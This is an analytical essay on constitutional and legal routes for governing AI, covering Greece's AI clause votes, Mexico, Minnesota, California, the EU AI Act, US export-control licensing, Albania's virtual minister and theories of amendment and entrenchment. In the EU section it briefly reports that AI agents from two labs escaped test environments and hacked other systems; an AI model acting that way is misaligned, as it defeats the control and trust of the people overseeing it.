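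| Greece, February 2026 | AI must serve freedom and prosperity | Rights | Passed both votes in the first parliament; needs 180 of 300 votes in the next |
| Minnesota, March 2026 | Free speech does not apply to AI | Rights | In committee in April 2026 |
| Mexico, August 2026 | Gives Congress power to legislate on AI | Competence | Introduced; reform apparently still pending in September 2026 |
| California, December 2026 | AI may not replace human lawmaking | Structure | Introduced |

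### Greece's clause and its two parliaments

The Greek constitution has had an article on the internet since 2001, and the government wants to add one on AI. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis began the revision on 2 February 2026 by writing to the members of parliament in his conservative party, New Democracy. They sent suggestions, and three months later the party had a list of 30 provisions to revise, according to The Press Project, a Greek news site. In Newsday's English version, the proposed Article 5B states that AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society" and that its risks must be reduced and its advantages used.

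Mitsotakis argued that a constitution revised now should look after the world today's children will live in, and that AI already dominates public life. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, called the changes a long-term guardrail and said that AI touches every human right in daily life. Greece has more reason than most countries to think about this because it has modernised its border surveillance and tax administration, and Greeks can now arrange a divorce or buy a football ticket through one government platform.

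Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in To Vima that a vague reference to AI would be symbolic. He argues that constitutions exist to limit power, and that software now exercises power when it helps decide who gets a benefit or a tax audit. He wants enforceable duties. Under his proposal, citizens could challenge a decision, a human would remain answerable for it, and independent auditors could examine the system. The state would also have to prevent bias, and human judgement would prevail in decisions that change someone's life.

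The government's sentence contains none of these duties. Its grammatical subject is AI, which can't owe a duty, and it doesn't specify which authority must act or who could complain. Both sides of a lawsuit could also cite it, because a ministry could defend a surveillance system as one of the "advantages". Komaitis could still be too pessimistic about what judges might do with it. The German court derived a whole system of broadcasting rules from half a sentence, and any Greek court can refuse to apply a statute it finds unconstitutional. But the German phrase guaranteed a freedom, while the Greek one reads more like a policy goal.

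Revising the Greek constitution takes two parliaments, with an election between them. The first votes twice, at least a month apart, on which provisions to open for revision, and the second decides on the changes. A provision that gets at least 180 of the 300 votes in the first parliament needs only 151 in the second, while one that gets 151 to 179 in the first needs 180 in the second.

The first vote took place on 27 July. News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026) reports that the opposition parties refused to give any consent, and that most of New Democracy's provisions got between 158 and 161 votes. The second vote, on 16 September, ended the same way, with no provision reaching 180, as LiFO's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) confirms. Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) gives the figures for the AI clause:

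| Vote | Yes | No | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | 161 | 94 | 39 |
| 16 September 2026 | 161 | 95 | 37 |

The clause therefore survives, but the next parliament must approve it with at least 180 votes. The election is due by summer 2027. New Democracy won 158 seats in 2023, so even if it repeated that result, it would need 22 votes from other parties. Those votes may be available, because 37 members voted "present" in September, which means they declined to take a position for the time being. If they had voted yes, the clause would have had 198 votes.

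Hardly anyone seems to have based their vote on AI itself. In September the AI clause got exactly the same result as provisions on property and affordable housing, and the provisions on press freedom and universities differed by a single vote. The parties' public objections were also about the government. PASOK, the centre-left party, said that Mitsotakis had already violated what he proposed to revise, and the left-wing party SYRIZA said that New Democracy had no credibility on the subject. The opposition also had a tactical reason to withhold its votes. If it had brought the total to 180 now, a bare majority could have settled the final text after the election.

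If the clause passes, the Greek constitution will forbid another revision for five years. Changing the clause's wording after that would again require two parliaments.

### Mexico's search for a power over AI

Article 73 of the Mexican constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate, and AI is not among them. In July 2025, Iraís Reyes de la Torre, a deputy from the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano, proposed adding it. In her initiative, printed in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), she argues that without an express power, it is unclear whether Congress may regulate AI at all. The public sector was already using at least 119 AI systems, and the states had no common rules. She wrote that regulation should not depend on local discretion or on what courts decide afterwards. Her text would have required Congress to pass a general law on AI within 180 days of the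 amendment, after consulting universities, industry and civil society.

A year later the governing party, Morena, put forward its own version. La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) reports that Gabriela Jiménez, Morena's deputy leader in the lower house, proposed changing item XVII of Article 73. Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026) reports that the change was meant to let Congress pass laws on the "use and implementation" of AI systems.

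Item XVII, which she chose to amend, already gives Congress power over telecommunications, broadcasting, the internet and "information and communication technologies". A Mexican court could read those last words to include AI at least as easily as judges in London read "telegraphs" to include radio, so the amendment would mostly remove doubt. That may still be useful, because a company that dislikes a future AI law could otherwise spend years arguing that Congress had no power to pass it.

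The reform apparently had not passed by mid-September, when La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported that a party bloc would support President Claudia Sheinbaum's call for regulation once the constitutional change was approved. In October, *Diputados alistan comisión para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial* (Castellanos, 2026) reported that the lower house was preparing a committee on AI. Morena and its allies had the votes to amend the constitution in 2024, so a delay probably reflects their priorities more than the difficulty of the procedure.

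In the United States, hardly anyone doubts that Congress could regulate AI as interstate commerce. The dispute is about whether Congress should stop the states from regulating it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override many of them. By then state legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026).

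### Two American states

One of those bills, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026), proposes a constitutional amendment. Minnesota's constitution says that "all persons may freely speak, write and publish their sentiments on all subjects". The amendment would add that this right "does not apply to artificial intelligence". Members of both parties support the bill. It went to a Senate committee on 4 March 2026 and, as far as Bomboy reported, was still there in mid-April. Its sponsors wanted voters to vote on the amendment in November 2026.

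Erin Maye Quade, one of the sponsors, points to a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide, in which the company Character.AI claimed that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot told him. She argues that free speech protects human beings from punishment and that AI programs are not people. John Coleman of FIRE, a free-speech group, agrees that AI isn't an independent speaker but draws the opposite conclusion, because he regards it as a tool, like a camera or a printing press, whose users keep their rights. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that Americans have traditionally used state constitutions to expand their liberties.

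The amendment's wording doesn't distinguish a chatbot that talks by itself from a person who publishes an essay written with a chatbot's help, so both camps could be right about AI and still disagree about the amendment. The existing text already limits the right to "persons", so the amendment is hardly needed for the chatbot, and it could do harm in the case of the essay. It would also have made no difference in the Florida case, because Character.AI relied on the federal Constitution, which no state can amend by itself.

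On 7 December 2026, California assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced a constitutional amendment that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in the legislative process and invalidate any law that AI had drafted, according to Focal News' *California Assemblymember Maggy Krell Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI From Replacing* (2026). KCLU's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reported the proposal the same day. A second Focal News report, *California Lawmaker Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI From Drafting Legislation* (2026), quotes the argument that "AI is not the 4th branch of government". The legislature and then the voters would have to approve the amendment.

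A ban on replacing human decisions with AI would change little for now, because nobody has proposed letting software vote. A ban on drafting bills with AI would matter immediately, since legislators in several states and in Congress admit to using it to help write them. The drafting ban would also be hard to enforce. A company that wanted to escape a new law could sue and demand every draft, hoping to find a paragraph that came from a chatbot, and a court might have to void a statute that every legislator had read and supported.

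### Europe's statute

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI through ordinary law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, rests on the treaty articles that let the EU regulate the common market and protect personal data. The EU did not have to amend its treaties to pass the act, much as the US Congress did not need a constitutional amendment to regulate aircraft because it could use its existing power over commerce.

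The EU's AI Act covers some government uses of AI as well as the products companies sell. For example, it bans systems that score people on their social behaviour and restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. It does not cover national security or military uses, where outside checks on AI are weakest.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). It may soon use these powers. Reuters (December 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments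 and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU would have to agree on an amendment to bring the tests under the Act.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In the United States, the federal government has mostly acted through the executive. An order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes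 that this amounts to licensing in practice.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreigners. An export rule could also take an AI model off the domestic market, probably because an online model has users everywhere. Congress passed the main export control statute in 2018, before anyone sold access to large language models, and has never voted on whether the executive may decide which models Americans can use. For now, the executive has settled through its own practice who holds that power.

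Courts have had little chance to disagree. The 2018 statute exempts export decisions from most ordinary judicial review, and when a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, there is no order to challenge. A constitutional claim would still be possible. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export rules on encryption software violated the First Amendment because they required a mathematician to get a licence before publishing his code. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the question remains open.

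Defenders of the controls can say that the controls addressed a possible danger quickly and that the models were back within three weeks. But it is hard to judge whether the danger was real. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. A licensing statute would at least have had to state the grounds for refusing a model.

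### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, used executive practice to address a question of government structure. In September 2025 he announced that Diella, a software assistant that already helped people use the government's online services, would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption.

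Albania's opposition called the appointment of an AI program as minister unconstitutional. Under the Albanian constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament, meaning an adult citizen, can become a minister. The requirement matters because parliament can question a minister and voters can blame one, but questioning or blaming a program does no good.

The president's decree avoided most of the legal problem by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A human therefore still answers for what Diella does, as Komaitis would want, and the title is largely symbolic. But if the prime minister controls the software and the software chooses the winners of tenders, he gains influence over contracts that separate agencies used to award. There are also still people behind the software, and in December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that developed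 Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

### What judges have decided

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued the most thorough constitutional rulings on governments' own use of such software in February 2023, when it examined laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg search and connect their databases automatically. Hesse used software from Palantir. The Court held that combining data is a new intrusion on informational self-determination, even if the police collected every item lawfully. It allowed far-reaching analysis only where something as important as a person's life is in sufficiently concrete danger. It also said that self-learning systems need special safeguards, because officers may not be able to follow how these systems reach a result. Campaigners challenged a similar Bavarian law in July 2025.

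In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical costs. The Court found no breach of the right to a fair procedure, since the judge had reached his decision first and used the program only to add to his reasons. It told the judiciary to write guidelines on AI use and said that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning.

American rulings on AI in 2025 and 2026 have mainly been about speech. In the Florida case, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Bomboy reports that the court ruled against the company's free-speech claim and that the parties later settled. The ruling was narrower than the debate in Minnesota suggests, because Conway only refused to dismiss the lawsuit at the outset. Because of the settlement, no higher court considered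 the question. Conway relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in the 2024 social media case, in which Barrett asked whether a decision still expresses a human view if a company leaves it to AI.

A person who uses AI to say something has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reports that in 2025 a federal judge blocked, under the First Amendment, a California law restricting deceptive AI-generated material around elections. One plaintiff had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice. Together, the two cases leave room for the distinction that the Minnesota amendment does not make.

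The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also reached the courts. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government from treating the company as a supply-chain risk, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The next month, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute. Both decisions were preliminary and concerned a company's right to disagree with its customer. Neither decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, which was the subject of the original disagreement.

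So far, rights disputes over AI have gone to judges, as they did with earlier technologies. Plaintiffs have included a bereaved mother, a satirist and a software company. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* may eventually limit what police can do with AI.

### Two doublings

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months.

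The first Greek parliament did its part in 226 days, or about 7.4 months, from Mitsotakis's letter of 2 February to the vote of 16 September. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task AI models could manage grew roughly fourfold in that time. By METR's own figures, the best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is one doubling every 4.2 months, which would make the increase 3.4-fold. This check is only rough because METR changed to harder tasks in between.

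The same calculation for other steps gives very different results:

| Step | Days | Growth at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models | 19 | 1.1 times |
| Between the two Greek votes | 51 | 1.4 times |
| Deadline for a general AI law in Reyes's Mexican proposal | 180 | 3.1 times |
| Mitsotakis's letter to the second Greek vote | 226 | 4.2 times |
| Mitsotakis's letter to an election in early July 2027 | 515 | 26 times |

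The last row assumes that the trend continues, which nobody can know. Extending it through the five years in which Greeks could not revise the clause again gives a factor of about 100,000, or single tasks that would take a person more than a thousand working years. Extrapolating that far is too unreliable to tell us much about AI.

Offices adopt software much more slowly than companies improve it, so the fourfold rise does not mean that Greek ministries could do four times as much with AI in September as in February. A system that succeeds half the time is also far too unreliable to decide who gets a pension. Task length is not a reliable guide to danger either, because a camera system can recognise faces all day without doing anything that METR would count as a long task.

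The calculation does show that legislators can't assume the technology they debate will still be in use when they finish. How much that matters depends on how detailed the text is. The Greek clause mentions no capability, so a fourfold rise doesn't make it outdated. A detailed statute can become outdated more easily, and passing one can be slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules after ChatGPT became popular, and the Commission could not enforce them until more than five years after its original proposal.

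## Which route would best keep legitimacy and flexibility if AI changed state capacity?

Amendment usually has the best claim to legitimacy, ordinary law is easier to correct, and courts can act when politicians won't. Lawyers have made careful arguments for each route, but mostly about the United States, and they haven't considered a technology that increases the government's power without any change in the rules. Some of their premises fail in that situation.

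A combination of two routes would probably work best, because no single route seems to preserve both legitimacy and flexibility well enough. A short constitutional clause would require the government to get permission before using a powerful new means of enforcement, and ordinary laws would grant that permission for a limited time. Such a clause has weaknesses too, and a country whose government controls the amendment procedure may never adopt one.

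### Why supermajorities might make good rules

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport think the US Constitution should change only by formal amendment, because supermajority rules, which require broad consensus (two-thirds of the votes, for example), tend to produce good provisions. In *A pragmatic defense of originalism*, McGinnis argues that a bare majority would entrench divisive rules, partly for fear that its opponents would entrench theirs first, and that the losers would then feel less loyalty to the constitution. The law blog Double Aspect's post *Not So Super Majorities* (2014) replies that the consensus behind a rule may not last. If only a supermajority can repeal the rule, it can survive long after most people have turned against it. The post instead bases legitimacy on agreement about the procedure, which better explains why people obey old provisions they dislike.

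A high threshold also leaves few proposals with a realistic chance, so people can examine each one more thoroughly, as McGinnis argues in *Protecting the Originalist Constitution*. But it encourages bargaining. Double Aspect mentions the "trading of fish for rights" that preceded Canada's 1982 constitution, and the compromise that protected slavery in the American one.

The third premise is that people choose fairer rules when they can't easily repeal them, because they don't know how a rule will affect them or their children decades later. A review in Law & Liberty finds this too optimistic. A governing party knows it will be the first to use new AI surveillance software, but not who will control it in ten years. The argument therefore works best where parties expect to lose office from time to time.

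McGinnis and Rappaport also expect minorities to block rules that would hurt them. Bloom and Tebbe (2015), in *Countersupermajoritarianism*, answer that a supermajority can still impose heavy burdens on a small group, and that the high threshold then makes those burdens hard to remove. They cite May's theorem, which shows that in a vote between two options, only majority rule treats all voters equally and both options equally, whereas a supermajority rule favours whatever is already in place.

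A higher voting threshold blocks more bad proposals but also more good ones. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a proposal, and each has a 60 percent chance of judging it correctly. A simple majority would adopt a good proposal about 98 percent of the time and a bad one about 2 percent of the time. A two-thirds threshold would block almost all bad proposals, but it would adopt good ones only about 8 percent of the time. Real voters influence one another and disagree about what "good" means, so the exact figures matter little. Still, a high threshold makes sense only if a bad rule would do much more harm than the absence of a good one.

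That condition may not hold for AI. The failure of Australia's aviation amendment left the federal government with too little power, but if an amendment to limit AI surveillance failed, the government's power would keep growing.

### Leaving it to judges

Strauss, who thinks amendments have mostly been irrelevant, also thinks courts are the better route. In *The Living Constitution* (2010) he argues that American constitutional law works like the common law. Judges decide case by case, starting from earlier rulings and adjusting them in light of what is fair and workable. Small steps limit the damage from any one mistake, and precedent keeps judges from simply imposing their own views.

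Steilen, in *Reason, the Common Law, and the Living Constitution*, doubts that this method can support everything Strauss credits to it, such as strong protection for people who advocate breaking the law. The objection matters for AI because common sense often favours the government, and many people would think it fair, for example, to punish every lawbreaker.

The claim about precedent is also doubtful. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, cites a study of federal appeals courts suggesting that precedents constrain judges at first, but that judges' own preferences matter more as rulings accumulate and give them more to choose from. Another study found that Supreme Court justices on opposite sides of a case mostly cite different precedents. Merrill concludes that small adjustments are easy and tend to follow the judges' politics, while fundamental corrections are nearly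 impossible. This makes precedent poorly suited to a technology that changes quickly.

Critics also object that a few judges are deciding for everybody. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Change, Article V, and the Presidential Election* contrasts the broad agreement behind an amendment with a majority vote among nine people. Bloom and Tebbe reply that the Supreme Court has rarely gone against public opinion. If so, the Court offers a kind of legitimacy, but less protection for people the public wants punished.

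In *Constitutional Amendments and the Constitutional Common Law*, the law professor Adrian Vermeule (2006) finds no general reason to prefer either amendment or judicial updating, since each works best under particular conditions. He thinks scholars have often favoured judges for reasons that fail when the two methods are compared fairly. An amendment takes great effort at the start, because its supporters must win over large majorities, but it can then settle a question in one sentence. Judicial updating spreads the burden over years of lawsuits, during which officials and citizens have to guess what the law is. For AI, this suggests using an amendment to decide who must authorise a powerful system, and courts to decide whether a particular use of it goes too far.

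AI might make courts faster, but it would not remove the need for judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked two 2024 language models the questions from the Supreme Court's recent cases on abortion and affirmative action. Both models reversed their answers every time they were given a standard counterargument. Newer models may be more consistent, but someone still has to choose the question and the theory of interpretation the model should follow.

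### Leaving it to legislators

Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, argues against using courts to change a text that is nearly impossible to amend. In his view, good law develops when legislators write a rule, judges interpret it, and legislators correct the judges where necessary. When nobody can amend the text, legislators can't make those corrections, and power moves from voters to judges.

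Merrill proposes that when judges can decide a case under either of two texts, they should use the one that is easier to amend, such as a statute instead of the Constitution. When they must interpret the Constitution, he thinks they should keep to its settled meaning, an approach he names after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. People who want change would then have to persuade legislators. He points to the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling on taking private land, after which some 45 states passed new limits. If any of those limits prove unwise, a state can repeal them much more easily than anyone could overturn a Supreme Court ruling.

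The weakest premise is that legislators will respond. By Merrill's own count, Congress overrode the courts' interpretations of statutes about fifteen times a year in the 1990s and about three times a year after 1998. He describes major regulatory statutes as almost as hard to change as the Constitution. Homeowners are also numerous and well organised, unlike most people a police computer singles out. Kerr and Solove's disagreement about whether Congress keeps up with surveillance applies here too.

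It is also unclear what a judge should preserve when only cost held the government back. The settled rule may be that police can watch anyone in public, while their settled practice is to watch very few people. Once surveillance is cheap, a judge must choose between preserving the rule and preserving the practice. Merrill likes to leave details to executive agencies because they can revise their rules quickly, but with AI the agency may be the body whose power needs limiting.

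### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Lead in petrol was one of his examples. When its dangers became a public issue, carmakers and refineries had already spent decades designing engines and fuels around it.

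Portugal's clause on punched-card records shows the risk of acting early. Acting late is more dangerous than usual when the technology increases state capacity, because the government gains an interest in keeping the technology. For example, a finance ministry that relies on automated fines will oppose a law that halves them.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and whose errors soon become visible. That favours ordinary law, but it also allows one kind of early constitutional rule, which sets who must approve the use of AI. Legislators already know enough to decide that, even if they know too little about AI to regulate its details. Germany effectively had this kind of rule for police microphones in private homes before 1998, because police could not install them until two-thirds of parliament had agreed.

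A permission rule would also delay useful systems, such as software that finds tax fraud or speeds up pension claims. Small trials with a fixed end date would reduce the delay and give legislators some of the knowledge they lack. But the trials would also begin to create a lobby for keeping the system, so the end date would have to be enforced.

### Mistakes that last

Some mistakes could be much harder to reverse than Collingridge expected. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether AI that could do nearly all human intellectual work would allow an institution to keep the same goals indefinitely. In the past, institutions' goals changed because rulers died, successors disagreed with them, and officials drifted from their instructions. AI systems could store the founders' aims in many identical copies, check the copies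 against one another, and consult them whenever a new question arose. They think such an institution could last for millions of years if it also had no serious military rival.

This argument is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that AI systems would reliably pursue the goals people gave them and that one institution could become dominant. Both assumptions may be wrong. But a much weaker version of the argument is already relevant to constitutions. Countries often escape bad laws by no longer enforcing them, and they lose that option if software applies every law exactly as written.

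*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds a reason for haste. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that hard-to-reverse decisions would come in quick succession. At that pace, Greece, which forbids another constitutional revision for five years after the last one, would go through fifty years' worth of technical change before it could revise its constitution again. The forecast is disputed, but it would be risky to design an amendment as if it were certain to be wrong.

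Entrenchment protects people when it preserves their means of correcting mistakes, such as regular elections, independent courts and a legislature's power to switch a system off. It can trap them when it fixes a policy they may later need to change, or gives one office sole control of a powerful tool. A constitutional ban on autonomous weapons in domestic policing would fix a policy on one technology, but it would also preserve a means of correction, because the government would still depend on police officers who can refuse to fire on a crowd. The ban therefore seems worth entrenching, provided it covers only domestic policing and leaves the army free to defend the country against foreign attack.

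### When the government controls the route

All of this assumes that the people choosing the route want to limit the government. In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau (2013) uses the title phrase to mean amending or replacing a constitution to make a country much less democratic.

Hungary is one of his main examples. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote, according to *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele 2018). Amending the constitution took only one two-thirds vote in a single chamber. A clause required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but two-thirds could repeal the clause itself, and Fidesz did. By 2012 Hungary had a new constitution, a larger Constitutional Court with several new judges, and a long list of subjects on which changing the law required a two-thirds vote. If Orbán had lost the next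 election, his successor would have had to govern within limits Fidesz had set.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won two-thirds of the seats. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted the years Orbán had already served (Bayer (2026), in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*). On 13 July it passed an amendment meant to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Magyar accused of failing to resist Orbán's antidemocratic measures. The vote was 139 to 6 with Fidesz absent, and Fidesz called the amendment an unprecedented assault on democracy (Spike (2026), in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*). The amendment also limits members of parliament to twelve years and makes constitutional judges retire at 70, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal*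 (2026).

Orbán entrenched his power through an easy amendment procedure, which Magyar then used to start undoing it. A three-quarters threshold would have stopped Fidesz in 2010, but it would also have blocked the July 2026 amendment, which fell eleven votes short of the 150 needed. Neither of the 2026 amendments passed behind a veil of ignorance, because everyone knew whom they would affect first. The term limits are easier to defend than the removal of the president, since they also bind Magyar and make future governments easier to replace.

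Requiring a second vote after an election, as Greece does, would have slowed Fidesz. But Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again in 2014, under election rules it had rewritten, so the delay might not have stopped it. Mexico's telecommunications regulator also lost its independence after the governing coalition gained enough votes to amend the constitution.

Courts can fail in a similar way. Landau and Dixon, in *Abusive Judicial Review*, describe governments that take over a court and use it to remove limits on their own power. In February 2016, for example, Bolivian voters refused to let President Evo Morales run for another term. The following year the country's constitutional court let him run anyway, holding that term limits violated his human rights. A ruling like that can be more useful to a leader than an amendment, because it looks like independent legal advice and needs only a few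 judges' votes.

Ordinary majorities can do serious damage too. Poland's Law and Justice party won in 2015 but never had enough seats to amend the constitution, so it used ordinary statutes to take control of the body that nominates judges. These laws were easier to pass than Hungary's amendments and, in principle, easier to repeal. But after the party lost its majority in 2023, the president, who was its ally, could still veto or delay the repeals.

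AI could make each kind of abuse easier by helping a government monitor the legislators, judges and officials who might object. A safeguard is therefore weak if the executive can both operate the system and decide who may inspect it.

### Combining the routes

Combined designs try to make it hard for a government to gain a power and easy for others to take it away. A framework clause can make the power hard to gain. It might require a statute for any great expansion of the state's ability to detect or punish lawbreaking, and make each such statute lapse after five years. The clause names no technology, so it should not go out of date as Portugal's did.

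The vague words "greatly expand" would give judges a lot of discretion. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold cost test could make the wording more precise. Measuring inflation-adjusted costs against a fixed base year would keep a government from avoiding the rule by taking several smaller steps. The agency would probably dispute the figures, so an independent auditor should calculate them.

A constitution can also have different amendment rules for different parts. Dixon and Landau's *Tiered Constitutional Design* recommends this as a way to combine rigidity with flexibility. Israel's parliament can pass its constitutional laws by a simple majority, but it needs 80 of its 120 members to extend its own term (*The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*). A higher threshold makes sense there because a majority that could postpone elections could make any other mistake permanent. The threshold must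 also apply to changes to the threshold itself, which Hungary's four-fifths clause did not.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress widened surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the two that still had an expiry date became the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden disclosed the programme in 2013, opponents used the next expiry date, in June 2015, to get a statute that ended it. The deadline gave them leverage only because the public had found out about the programme.

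An amendment can also be temporary. Merrill cites the law professor Ozan Varol, who argues that temporary constitutions reduce the harm from errors because people can revise them in light of experience. The risk is that politicians will use temporary amendments to get around the ordinary rules. In 2020 Chile's Congress used them to let people withdraw pension savings, although normally only the president could propose a law on the subject. The Constitutional Tribunal struck one down that December in a decision that cited Landau's work, according to FSU College of Law.

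Mandatory review without a sunset is weaker, because nothing happens if the reviewers do nothing. The judges in the Kalkar case told parliament to re-examine nuclear law if the facts changed, but set no deadline. New York, by contrast, asks its voters every twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and in 2017 about 83 percent said no. They may have been right, but a vote on whether to reopen the whole constitution is a poor way to review one surveillance system.

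Hungary shows the danger of laws that only a supermajority can change. A safer version would require two-thirds of parliament to approve a new enforcement power but only an ordinary majority to withdraw it. The constitution would have to set this rule, because an ordinary majority can usually repeal a threshold set by an earlier majority. A government with two-thirds of the seats could still approve any power it wanted, so the five-year limit should apply as well.

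### A government that can punish every breach

Suppose a government acquires software that detects every breach of existing law and issues the penalty automatically. The routes would respond very differently.

| Route | Who acts first | Likely time | Who can block it | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive practice | The agency with the software | Days or weeks | Its political superiors; sometimes a court | A new order |
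| Ordinary law | Legislators or the government | Six months to several years | A majority in either chamber; in some countries, a president | Repeal by a later majority |
| Reinterpretation | Someone whom the agency has fined | About seven years | Judges who reject the claim | A new ruling or an amendment |
| Amendment | Legislators, or citizens in Switzerland | One year to several decades | A minority, such as thirteen US states | Another amendment |
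| Framework clause, statute and sunset | Legislators | Years for the clause, then months for each statute | A minority can block the clause; a little over a third of parliament can refuse permission | Expiry, or withdrawal by a simple majority |

The times are rough guesses based on earlier cases. For instance, Congress passed its wiretap law within six months of *Katz*, while Chatrie waited seven years for a Supreme Court ruling.

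**Executive practice.** The agency would start full enforcement, because the law already requires it to enforce the rules. In the earlier example, a $500 fine is imposed for one offence in a hundred. Suppose drivers in a large city commit a million such offences a year, so the city collects $5 million. If full enforcement cut offences by 90 percent, the city would still issue 100,000 fines and collect $50 million. The streets would be safer, and the city would have ten times as much revenue to protect. A new mayor could switch the system off in a day, but would have to replace $45 million a year in revenue.

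**Ordinary law.** Legislators could restore the old average penalty by cutting the fine from $500 to $5. They could not do the same for every crime, because few people would want burglary sentences divided by a hundred just because police caught more burglars. Legislators would have to decide which laws they want enforced in full. The Heritage Foundation's *Count the Code* (2022) estimated that American federal statutes contain more than 5,000 crimes. Congress would need many years to review them, and full enforcement would continue in the meantime.

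**Reinterpretation.** A driver with 200 fines could sue, but the grounds are unclear, because each fine is lawful and the government treats everyone alike. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, but a court might well look at each fine separately and find it reasonable. The driver would have a better chance challenging how the government detected the offences, because judges could treat continuous monitoring as a search. West Virginia's courts can also refuse to apply some criminal laws that officials have openly left unenforced for a long time. Extending that idea to laws that officials enforced only occasionally would be a big step, and it would let judges decide which statutes remain in force. German judges would find the case easier, because they routinely ask whether a burden on people's rights is proportionate.

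**Amendment.** An amendment could forbid fully automated punishment, but it would probably arrive last. Members of Congress have proposed more than ten thousand amendments since 1789, and the states have ratified 27, according to *Dispatches From Amendment Valley*. Swiss citizens could propose an amendment themselves but would still need the double majority. If the amendment banned too much, such as automated detection of tax fraud by large companies, correcting it would take another amendment.

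If the framework clause already existed, the agency would need Parliament's approval before switching on the software. Parliament could approve full enforcement for drunk driving and tax fraud, with suitable penalties, and leave other offences to ordinary policing. Enforcement of any offence it had not considered would stay as it was. Legislative delay would then do much less harm, because it would postpone the new power instead of letting the agency use it unchecked. If the software came before the clause, a statute with the same default would be the quickest substitute, though a later majority could repeal it.

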